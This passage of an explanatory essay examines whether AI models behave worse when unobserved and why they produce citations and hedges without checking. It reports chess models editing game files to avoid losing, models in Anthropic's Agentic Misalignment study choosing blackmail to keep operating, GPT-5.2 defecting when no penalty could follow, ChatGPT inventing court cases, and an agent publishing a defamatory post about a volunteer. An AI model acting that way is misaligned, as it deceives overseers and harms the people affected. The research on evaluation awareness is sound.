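| D | Nothing, because an editor rewrites the version A articles in the tone of version B and keeps every claim |

Researchers would then train separate copies of the same base model on each version, using several random starts and identical later training. They would test each copy on a task unrelated to charities, such as summarising a lawsuit filing it can't open.

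If the model trained on B invented fewer accusations than the one trained on A, the writers' accountability would have influenced the model. Version D would help show what the model had learned. If training on D reduced invented accusations as much as training on B, the model would probably have learned a careful tone, because D contains all of A's mistakes. Version C matters because much of the corpus comes from people who worry more about complaints than errors. A model trained on C might leave out true accusations along with false ones.

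The experiment would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Xing and colleagues got large effects from about 1.2 million tokens, or roughly 900,000 words, which would be 1,800 articles of 500 words. With 180 writers, each would have to write ten articles for each of the first three versions. The main weakness is that the model would train on the articles only after it had finished pretraining. In Minder and colleagues' models, values introduced late had little effect on how they responded to the dilemmas. If the copies all behaved the same, it might be because the articles came too late.

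## Whether models behave worse when told nobody is watching

We can find out what a model inherited by changing its training text, or by keeping the model the same and changing whether anyone seems to be watching it. Suppose a charity asks a chatbot to write its annual letter to donors and pastes in accounts with $4,000 missing. A careful accountant would mention the gap. The chatbot might too, but the donors would want to know whether it does so every time or only when the prompt refers to an auditor.

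### Two hypotheses

The chatbot has an unconditional habit if it mentions the gap every time, with or without signs of an observer, and a conditional policy if it mentions the gap only when the context suggests observation or consequences.

Let w be the probability that someone is watching, as far as the model can infer from the context. Suppose the model breaks a norm at the rate r₁ when someone is certainly watching and r₀ when certainly nobody is. Its overall rate is then

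r = w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₀

If a model behaves well out of unconditional habit, r₁ and r₀ are equal, so telling it that nobody is watching changes nothing. If it follows a policy that depends on being watched, r₀ is higher than r₁. For example, if r₁ is 1% and r₀ is 20%, lowering w from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the rate of bad behavior from 2.9% to 18.1%. Real models may well fall somewhere between these two cases, so the size of the difference matters more than whether there is one.

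People often write about reputation, so a model has plenty of text from which it could learn to behave differently when watched. Knowing that a clerk is more likely to empty the till after the manager has gone home helps a model predict the text of a novel. Models do seem to know how reputations work. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 prompts in which one person helps or refuses to help another, and asked whether that person deserved a good reputation. Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping people in good standing and disapproved of refusing. Most also approved of helping people in bad standing, but Llama 3.3 70B came close to a stricter rule under which one should refuse. These judgments show knowledge of a norm about other people, which a model could have without doing anything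 to protect its own reputation.

It is also reasonable to expect a model to write carefully whether or not anyone is watching. A newspaper story seldom mentions the lawyer who read it, and an annual report doesn't describe the shareholders who might sue. So a model finds careful wording on millions of pages that contain no sign of who could punish the author. To learn that care depends on being watched, it would have to connect those pages with the novels and management books that explain why people are careful. It is probably easier for the model to learn to write carefully whenever the text is a news story.

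### What people do when the penalties stop

People are the natural comparison, since the model learned from them. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into anonymous groups of four. In each period, every player got 20 tokens and could keep them or put some into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A player who put in c tokens, in a group that put in C tokens altogether, therefore earned

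20 − c + 0.4 × C

If all four players put in everything, each earned 32. If only one player kept everything, that player earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

Everyone played ten periods like this and ten periods in which players could also punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that period by a tenth and cost the punisher at least one token. Purely selfish players would never pay to punish anyone, so in theory the option should not have changed contributions. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

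| Groups | Periods | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every period | All ten | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled every period | Last | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | All ten | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same members throughout | Last | 3.2 | 18.2 |

When the experimenters removed the option to punish, contributions fell at once, and ten periods of contributing left no visible habit. In the reshuffled groups, players who had just finished the punishment periods contributed an average of 2.7 tokens in one session and 4.0 in another, compared with 4.5 in the one session that began without punishment. The pattern was similar in the groups with fixed members, which averaged about 7.4 tokens after punishment and 7.6 before it.

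Being seen was not enough to keep players' contributions up. Fehr and Gächter ran two sessions in which players saw every individual contribution but couldn't punish anyone, and contributions were no higher than in the usual sessions without punishment, where players learned only the group's total. This matters for tests on models because a prompt can mention an observer without giving that observer any power.

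A later experiment, reported in *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016), found more evidence of habit. In the first stage, 96 people played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In half of the sessions, games lasted eight rounds on average, long enough for players to reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. In the other half, games usually ended after one round, and the payoff for exploiting a partner was higher. People learned to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones.

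Then everyone played one-shot anonymous games in which generosity could bring no reward. In one of them, a player decided how much of a sum to give someone else. People who had played the long games gave away 22.7% on average, against 9.5% for people who had played the short ones. In an online repeat with 237 Americans, the figures were 27.4% and 16.5%. The recipients in the repeat had not taken part in the earlier games, so they couldn't have earned any gratitude. No group skipped the first stage, so the long games may have made people more generous, or the short games may have made them less generous.

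Differences in design help explain why the two experiments seem to contradict each other. Fehr and Gächter's players stayed in the same game, were told that the rules had changed and could watch the group's total fall. Peysakhovich and Rand's players moved to unfamiliar games and got no feedback between decisions, so they had more reason to fall back on whatever had worked before. The carry-over also came mainly from the 65 people who got at least one question wrong on a short test that rewards stopping to think. Among the 31 with perfect scores, the researchers found no significant effect.

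Habits of this kind can fade. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, a post by one of the psychologists involved, describes another study, in which people visited a laboratory twice and made anonymous decisions about sharing money and giving to charity. They gave less on the second visit. The psychologists had predicted this because they expected people to notice during the first visit that nobody thanked them for being generous or got angry when they were stingy.

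A chatbot is more like a person on the first visit. Its weights don't change between conversations, so it can't gradually learn that it got away with something unless developers train it on those conversations.

### Choices labelled public or anonymous

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested language models on the prisoner's dilemma. In one test, a model played a single round against a stranger with a public score between −5 and +5. In half of the prompts, they told the model that its choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents, and that cooperating would raise its own score by one while defecting would lower it by one. In the other half, they told the model that its choice was anonymous and would not be recorded.

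The five models were small and open. Three of them (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Olmo-3-7B-Think) were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B, were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Jung and colleagues report results by family, not for each model.

| Family | Extra cooperation when the choice was public | Extra cooperation with high-scoring strangers over low-scoring ones |
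|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11.6 points | 53.2 points |
| Instruction-tuned | 3.9 points | 37.2 points |

The reasoning models' behavior partly fit a conditional policy. They cooperated more in public than in private for most of the stranger's possible scores. In private, they sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect +5 than against one with +4, which Jung and colleagues read as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners when doing so has no consequences. The instruction-tuned models' gap between public and private cooperation could easily be noise. If each family made 1,000 choices, split evenly between public and anonymous, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points. At some scores, these models cooperated more in private.

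In both families, the stranger's reputation mattered several times more than the model's own. A one-round game gives the models little reason to protect their reputations, because the promised future opponents never arrive and the prompt doesn't specify how much a point of reputation is worth. The weaker effect of the model's own reputation could reflect this setup or a general insensitivity to being seen.

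The public notice also gave the model two pieces of information, that others would see its choice and which choice earned a higher score. A model that tends to choose higher numbers would cooperate more under that notice even if it had learned nothing about reputations. A version that mentioned future observers but left out the scoring would separate the effect of being observed from the effect of the scoring.

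A single sentence that doesn't mention observers can also change these models' behavior. In another of the study's tests, models played 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or exploitative. Qwen3-8B cooperated with the generous programs 53 percentage points more often than with the exploitative ones. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total, the difference rose to 80 points. That 27-point increase is more than twice the reasoning models' gap between public and anonymous choices, although the two tests measure different things. Llama-3.1-8B showed no improvement with the same reminder.

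Qwen's written reasoning gives some idea of why the reminder helped. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, then in this game cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns

5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Defecting always comes out ahead of cooperating by p + 1. Qwen repeated this calculation round after round, as if its choice had no effect on what the partner would do next. In an anonymous one-round game, the calculation is correct, so a model that defects there is behaving selfishly but also answering a textbook question correctly. That makes the prisoner's dilemma a fairly mild test of conduct.

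### The last round

In the last round of a repeated game, a partner can no longer retaliate, and a player who keeps count can work this out without being told. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had commercial models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. The instructions presented it as a choice between two projects, Green and Blue. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 7.

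Three recent models cooperated at similar rates when averaged over all rounds, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 56.7%, GPT-5.2 at 54.4% and Gemini 3 at 52.3%. But their choices in the last round differed sharply when the partner followed a generous strategy. Claude always cooperated, while GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if it had been told that the partner was cooperative. If it had been told that the partner was competitive, its choice depended partly on the facial expressions the partner's avatar had shown.

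This is probably the clearest sign of a conditional policy in any of these games, and only one of the three models shows it consistently. It could not be predicted from GPT-5.2's average conduct, and someone who tested the model only in the middle of the game would have seen a reliable partner.

Claude's behavior in the last round looks like an unconditional habit, but other explanations are possible. The model might not have worked out that defecting had a higher payoff. That seems unlikely, since all three models cooperated every time in a variant where cooperating was also the selfish choice, so they could apparently read a table of payoffs. Claude might also have followed a rule such as "copy the partner's last move", which would lead it to cooperate with a generous partner to the end. That would be a habit of reciprocity, and it might not survive a partner who behaves badly. The models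 generally did defect in the last round against exploitative partners.

No penalty can follow a choice made in the last round, but whoever set up the game can still read it. In that respect, GPT-5.2 behaved like Fehr and Gächter's players when others could see their contributions but couldn't punish them.

Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) behaved in the last round much as they had before it. Together with Jung and colleagues' results, this suggests that models which reason at length adapt more to the consequences they face. Similarly, people with perfect scores in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment seemed to carry less habit into the new games. But de Melo and colleagues point out that their newer models differ from the older ones in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning, so the resemblance to people could be a coincidence.

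### Debates under observation

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) varied what a prompt said about observers while keeping the task the same. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence is conscious. The researchers used the ratio of distinct words to total words as a rough measure of how varied the vocabulary was, and recorded how much it rose between the first and last rounds.

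| What the prompt told the debaters | Rise in word variety (%) | Average message (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9 | 1,205 |
| Someone is monitoring and evaluating them | 24.2 | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring them, and no humans are | 22.2 | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring them, in a closed sandbox | 20.6 | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the intended audience but are not monitoring | 17.7 | 1,239 |

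The only statistically significant difference in word variety, after correction for the number of comparisons, was between the first row and the last. The order of the first four rows fits the idea that GPT-5.2 adjusts to being watched, but the difference between monitored and unmonitored debaters (24.9 against 20.6) was not significant. Neither was the difference between human and automated monitors, though Covas and Hidalgo Toledo draw conclusions from it about whether AI systems should audit other AI systems.

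They also report a second run that produced almost the same averages for the four conditions it covered, with three matching to one decimal place. With 20 sessions per condition and this much variation between sessions, the averages from two separate runs should typically differ by a point or two. The runs may therefore not be fully independent, so it would be unwise to count the second as a proper replication.

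The study measures style, not conduct. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the messages and found that monitored debaters argued no better than unmonitored ones. The monitored debaters used more numbered lists and bold headings, while the unmonitored ones wrote more flowing prose. GPT-5.2 also has nothing to gain by breaking a norm in a philosophical debate, so a model with an unreliable character could produce the same results as one with a sound character.

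### Scenarios that a model takes for tests

A useful test must tempt the model to misbehave (g > 0 in the earlier rule), because otherwise there is nothing for fear of a penalty to prevent. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, describes two studies that do this. In one, Palisade Research had models play chess from a losing position against a strong program. Reasoning models often edited the game's files instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after a hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

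The other is *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They placed models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them access to sensitive information and threatened their goals or their continued operation. The models sometimes chose blackmail when that was the most direct way to keep pursuing their objective, and in an extreme version some withheld a life-saving action for the same reason. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it had written that the situation seemed real than when it had written that it was probably being tested.

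Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It may show up in what the model writes, or only in its internal activity. It is a serious problem for predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use, because a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested would behave best when researchers measure it.

The blackmail result fits a conditional policy, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide, because the researchers did not randomly assign which runs Claude Opus 4 would take for real. In the runs where it wrote about a possible test, it may also have thought longer or more sceptically about everything, and that alone could have led to better choices. It is also unclear whether the model judged the threat to be real before it chose blackmail. A model already inclined to blackmail might be more likely to write that the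 threat is real, since the blackmail makes little sense otherwise. De Melo and colleagues warn that a model's explanations of its choices may be rationalisations, and the same is true of its remarks about whether a scenario is a test.

A model that believes it is being tested also has two possible reasons not to blackmail the executive. Someone is watching, which matters if the model behaves well only when watched. And the executive is fictional, so blackmailing him would neither hurt him nor protect anything. A model could refrain for the second reason without caring about observers at all.

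Researchers can get better evidence about the cause by changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the prompt the same. They could steer the model's internal activity from "obvious test" towards "ordinary request", much as others steered models with the evil vector. If this made blackmail more common, and an equally strong push in a random direction did not, the belief would be a likely cause.

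### Told yes, told no and told nothing

The simplest test is to tell a model that nobody is watching, but that statement is unusual. People who ask a chatbot for a letter to donors don't normally add that nobody will monitor the answer, whereas experimenters do, and so do users who want the model to break its rules. A model that has learned this might treat the statement as a sign of a test, which would raise w, the weight it gives to being watched, when the experimenter means to lower it.

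The table shows how much this could matter for a model with a conditional policy. It uses the earlier rates of 1% when watched and 20% when unwatched. The values of w are invented.

| What the prompt says | w if the model takes it at face value | Norms broken | w if the model suspects a test | Norms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is watching | 0.95 | 2.0% | 0.95 | 2.0% |
| Nothing about watching | 0.50 | 10.5% | 0.50 | 10.5% |
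| Nobody is watching | 0.10 | 18.1% | 0.80 | 4.8% |

The suspicious model breaks norms less often when told that nobody is watching than when told nothing. An experimenter who compared only the first and third rows would find rates of 2.0% and 4.8% and might conclude that observers hardly matter. But in ordinary use, where nobody mentions observers, the rate would be 10.5%.

Telling a model that it is being watched, telling it that it isn't, and telling it nothing about observation are therefore three separate conditions, and the studies of public choices and monitored debates lack the third. Jung and colleagues did include ten control trials, but these left out the stranger's reputation and still described the choice as anonymous. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo told their unmonitored debaters that they were "absolutely NOT" under observation. The researchers argue that GPT-5.2 must have understood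 the denial, since it didn't respond as if the "NOT" were missing. That is reasonable, but the model may have understood the denial without believing it.

The sentence also has effects in the opposite direction. In stories, a remark that nobody is watching often comes just before someone does something wrong. A model might continue that pattern and misbehave without anything like a calculation about reputation. The remark could also lead the model to infer a different author, someone whose work nobody checks instead of an accountant whose work others check. In either case, the model would behave worse after the cue, as a conditional policy predicts, but developers would need a different remedy than they would for such a policy. Giving the chatbot a more stable character might keep the inferred author from shifting, but it might not help if the character is already stable and cheats when it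 can.

So a model's behavior after it is told "nobody is watching", good or bad, doesn't prove whether it weighs consequences or has an unconditional habit. The last round of a repeated game avoids part of this problem because nobody tells the model that consequences have ended. GPT-5.2's defections in that round are harder to explain as a reaction to a suspicious prompt, although a 20-round game with a stranger may look like an experiment throughout.

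The charity's letter would be a better test because it looks like ordinary work. The treasurer could create the temptation by asking for a letter that will bring in as many donations as possible. Researchers could change one line of the background material and keep everything else the same, including the missing $4,000.

| Line in the background material | Who can check the letter | What they can do about an omission |
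|---|---|---|
| An external auditor reviews every letter and can have a misleading one withdrawn | Auditor | Withdraw it |
| A retired volunteer reads every letter for the charity's scrapbook | Volunteer | Nothing |
| Letters go straight to the printer | Nobody before printing | Nothing |
| The charity prints its letters on recycled paper | Not stated | Not stated |

The last line controls for the possibility that any added sentence might change the result, as the reminder to Qwen did. The third line suggests, without dramatic wording, that nobody will check the letter. The volunteer has the same role as Fehr and Gächter's observers, who could see everything but could not punish anyone.

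If the missing money appears in the letters equally often in all four versions, the chatbot has an unconditional habit, at least for this task. If it appears mainly when the auditor can withdraw the letter, and the volunteer makes no difference, the chatbot has learned something close to the reporter's rule, in which L stays at zero when the reader has no power.

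## Citations, hedges and apologies without the checking behind them

A language model in training sees only the finished text, as do donors who read the charity's letter. A lawyer may spend a morning confirming that a court decision supports her argument, but her brief shows only a one-line citation. The reporter's two days of getting bank records leave just as little trace. A model can therefore learn to produce citations, hedges and corrections without doing the work behind them, and readers may not notice until someone checks.

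### Why the format comes first

An American case citation contains the parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number, and the court and year. Suppose the series has 1,000 volumes of 1,500 pages each. A model that has learned the format but not a particular case can predict the abbreviation and the brackets almost perfectly, so its penalty for them is close to 0. For the volume number, it can only spread its probability evenly over 1,000 options, so the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. For the page number, the penalty is ln 1,500, or about 7.3.

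Learning the format lowers the penalty at every citation in the corpus, while learning one case's numbers lowers it only where that case appears, which might be twice. Training therefore teaches the format much more reliably than the numbers. When the model later writes a brief, it has to put some number after the names. If it guesses, the citation will look fine, but the chance that both the volume and the page are right is one in 1.5 million.

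Training text also contains few records of failed searches. A lawyer who can't find a case to support an argument usually drops the argument instead of writing in a brief that no court has agreed with it. In that text, "courts have long held that" is nearly always followed by a citation, so a model that writes those words will tend to supply one.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, which is listed in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. A man sued an airline over a personal injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. Their brief cited at least six decisions that no court had made, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, his lawyers submitted copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they cited more cases that don't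 exist.

In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for citing fake cases without checking them and for standing by those cases after others had doubted them.

Charlotin's database listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 by 17 May 2026, and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The database therefore grew by about five entries a day in 2026, compared with fewer than two a day in 2025, though the comparison is rough because Charlotin may add some decisions long after courts issue them. The database also leaves out fake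 citations that no court noticed, and it can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

This steady flow is surprising given the earlier rule about risky sentences. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up every case, so q is high, and L includes public humiliation as well as a fine. Some people in the database had less to lose. An Australian man who represented himself, for example, cited fictitious authorities and received no penalty. But the lawyers probably didn't realise they were taking a risk, because for most of their careers a well-formed citation had been good evidence that somebody had found the case.

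### Models without search

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references without letting them search, then looked for each reference in three databases. The share without a match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are slightly too high as estimates of made-up references, since a web search found that 8 of 75 sampled unmatched references were real.

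The errors suggest that models reproduce the format of a citation more reliably than the facts. Every model invented more references when asked for recent works than when asked for classics, which other authors cite often. Naser also describes an earlier study in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references about major depression, but 28% to 29% of those about less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. When at least three of Naser's ten models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time.

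Invented references don't imitate real ones perfectly. Naser trained a simple classifier on only the text of the references. Given one invented reference and one real one, it would score the invented one as more likely to be fake about 88% of the time.

Newer models don't always do better. The rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two versions of Claude Haiku. Most of these models are small and date from 2024 and 2025.

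*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models released in 2026 with 2025 models from the same three families (DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen) on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The newer models cited far more works. They also invented more references per answer in all four pairs of models, and several times more in three of them, although the share of references that were invented didn't always rise.

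The researchers conjecture that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that when the tool is missing, the models keep citing and make up what they would normally have retrieved. Nobody has tested this. If it is right, the models learned to cite while they were actually searching and kept the habit when they could no longer search. The habit would also have come from later training, so a model could learn the form of a citation without the searching behind it even where no accountable author is involved.

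### What looking things up repairs

A search engine can do some of the missing checking, but systems that use one still cite invented links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links that ten such systems gave as sources. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. The rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. Those reports averaged about 113 links each, of which about 15 were invented.

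Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano also ran the program, but it kept proposing links that the program had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

All these systems are from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may invent fewer links. But a careful lawyer checks more than whether a link works or a case exists.

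| What a careful lawyer does | What it leaves in the brief | Can an automatic lookup do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the case exists | A citation | Yes |
| Reads it to see whether it supports the point | The same citation | No |
| Checks whether a later court overruled it | Usually nothing | Often, with a legal database |
| Looks for cases that go the other way | Sometimes a citation | Only in part |

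The first two steps leave the same trace in the brief, so a reader can't tell whether the lawyer did both. Charlotin's entry for Mata lists seven instances of misrepresented case law in addition to the invented decisions. A lookup alone might not have caught those seven. Commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

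Authors with reputations to protect don't catch everything either. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that research papers increasingly cite works that don't exist. These citations are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few, probably because authors accept some of a model's suggestions without fully checking them. Future models may then learn from these papers, which are one of the formats that got a strong grade for accountability.

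### If the reference is right

A correct citation is still useful even if it comes from a chatbot that had nothing to lose by getting it wrong. If the chatbot names a real case that supports the argument, a lawyer can read the case and use it. People find books with library catalogues, which have no reputation to protect either.

This is a good reply, but it depends on readers checking. Suppose each of the 20 references in a report has a 5% chance of being invented. The chance that all of them are real is then

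0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If exactly one of the 20 citations is invented, a reader who looks up two of them has a 10% chance of catching it. Lowering the error rate to 0.5%, about what the link checker achieved, raises the chance that all 20 are real to about 90%.

Software can largely replace accountability in checking whether a source exists, but someone still has to read the source to check that it supports the claim. A lawyer who can be fined has a reason to read it before she files the brief. With a chatbot, that check is left to the reader, who may not know that nobody has done it.

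### Hedges that follow the topic

A hedge is harder to check than a citation because it describes how sure the writer is. Even in human writing it is an imperfect sign of doubt. The reporter who wrote "questions remain about $40,000" may have been certain that the treasurer stole it but afraid of being sued.

A further problem is that the writers a model learned from had different information than it has. An encyclopedia editor states the population of a small town without hedging because he or she looked it up. A model may use the same flat tone when it is guessing. It may also write "allegedly" in a crime story because reporters do, even if the user has pasted in the guilty verdict. Its hedges would then depend more on the topic than on how likely it is to be wrong.

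Researchers judge this by two standards. The first compares confidence with accuracy. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, about 70% of the claims a model marks "probably" should be true. The second, faithful calibration, compares the wording with the model's internal confidence, which researchers can estimate by, for example, asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answer changes. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores faithful calibration on a scale where 0.5 means the wording and the confidence are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. A model that firmly states a falsehood with high internal confidence does well on the second standard and badly on the first. Its answer may count as honest, but it doesn't help a lawyer who relies on it.

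*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models' answers favor a helpful, decisive tone over expressions of uncertainty, and so contain few hedges. It also cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% whether their explanations were good or bad. Those models are several generations old, but a constant 94% would be nearly useless from any model, even one that was right 94% of the time, because it wouldn't help readers tell which answers were wrong.

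The paper also cites a 2025 study, which found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious. A good doctor would probably explain the odds more carefully in those cases.

The problem may be partly fixable, since a 2025 fine-tuning method made models' hedges better calibrated. Models also seem to contain information that hedges could reflect, since Joshi and colleagues found signs inside Alpaca of whether its next answer would be true. Hedges may fail to reflect this information partly because common scoring rules reward guessing.

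### Saying sorry

People apologize to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) points out that chatbots routinely produce text with the linguistic form of an apology. Deb Roy's Atlantic essay *Words Without Consequence*, published on 15 February 2026, complains more broadly that chatbots now give advice, apologies and promises "while bearing no vulnerability for what they say". The MIT Center for Constructive Communication, which Roy directs, quotes this from the essay's opening lines.

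An employee who apologises for a mistake admits that it was hers. If she repeats it, her manager will be less forgiving, so her L has gone up, as it may have for the Italian MPs after a fact-check. That gives the manager some reason to expect better work from her. A chatbot's apology usually changes nothing beyond the conversation, because the next conversation starts with the same weights.

The reply about correct citations therefore works less well for apologies. Once a user has looked up a case, it no longer matters where the reference came from. But an apology is partly about what the person apologising will do next, which nobody can check by reading it. If a chatbot apologises and then fixes its mistake, the fix is the useful part.

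An apology could still mean something if the company that runs the chatbot took responsibility for it, because the company, unlike the model, has something to lose.

### An agent attacks a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026, an AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to speed up the library's code. The agent was built with OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out long tasks on its own. Shambaugh rejected the change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every contribution, and that he had written up this task so that beginners could practise on it.

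Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded to the rejection with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The post ran to about 1,100 words, and Shambaugh says the material the agent published included obvious factual errors. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog and hadn't read his version. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online, though most people would expect someone who was sorry to take it down.

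The Ars Technica reporter lost his job over a story about this attack. It appeared on 13 February and included quotes from Shambaugh that he had never said or written. His blog blocks AI tools, and he guesses that a chatbot failed to open the page and invented plausible quotes. If so, it made the same kind of mistake ChatGPT made with Riehl's lawsuit. Quotation marks are supposed to mean that someone copied the words from a source, but a model can put them around words it made up.

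Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), dated two days later, retracted the article and called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". Shambaugh thinks the system worked here, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to repair. But he could not find anyone to hold responsible for the agent's post.

### Who directed the agent

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see if it could contribute to scientific software, and claimed they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. Most of their messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After people objected to the post, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The operator also apologised to Shambaugh, but only "if" the experiment had harmed him, as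 quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The apology came from a human, but one who was anonymous and had little to lose by making it.

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, stand its ground and "stop hedging". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. A newspaper reporter given the same instructions would still have to get her story past a lawyer, but the agent published directly, so nobody could catch an overconfident claim before it appeared.

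Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot to write it. His best evidence is the activity log, which shows that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But this mainly shows that software was running, and the operator could have sent it messages at any time. Techdirt, in *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI*, thought the operator had probably prompted the attack.

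Nobody has verified the operator's statement or published the messages, so the question remains open. Even by the operator's account, a person gave the agent a blog, told it to answer people without asking first, and left it running for days after the attack. These decisions fall far short of ordering the attack, but someone could still be answerable for them.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use this case to argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try within them. They list 20 conditions that contribute to this and found 17 of them in OpenClaw. For a while, the agent, which had a name and a human-sounding identity, was the only participant anyone could identify, and nobody can punish an agent. They also accept that changing the arrangement could make accountability possible. Here, requiring websites to know who operates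 each agent might have been enough. Shambaugh wants a similar rule, along with liability for operators.

### A legal duty on providers

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, would place the responsibility on the companies that provide the models. They worry more about "careless speech" than about spectacular fabrications. They use the term for confident, plausible answers that contain small mistakes, oversimplifications or misleading references. Each such answer does little harm, but over time they could damage science, education and the public's shared knowledge.

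Defamation law is little help, because careless speech often has no particular victim to sue. Wachter and colleagues found that European law contains few duties to tell the truth, and these mostly cover particular professions, sectors or state bodies. They therefore propose a new legal duty for providers of general-purpose models to minimise careless speech, partly by drawing on a wider and more representative range of sources. They want open, democratic processes to guide efforts to make models more truthful. Their most promising precedent is a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

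The duty would raise L in the earlier rule for the one party that can retrain the model, which is an advantage over fining lawyers one at a time. But a provider could respond by making its chatbot vaguer, as the Italian MPs became when they were fact-checked. A chatbot that hedged every sentence would make fewer false claims but be less useful, so a regulator would have to penalise needless vagueness as well as error. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as true on disputed questions, which is harder than checking whether a case exists.

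Wachter and colleagues call language models "incidental truth tellers", meaning that their true answers result from probability and human feedback, not from any intention to tell the truth. This matters little to a reader who has a correct reference, but it matters more when checking is difficult, because the reader then has to rely on whatever made the model careful.

The duty would have done little about MJ Rathbun. Its operator said they had switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

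## What later training adds to inherited habits and what it undoes

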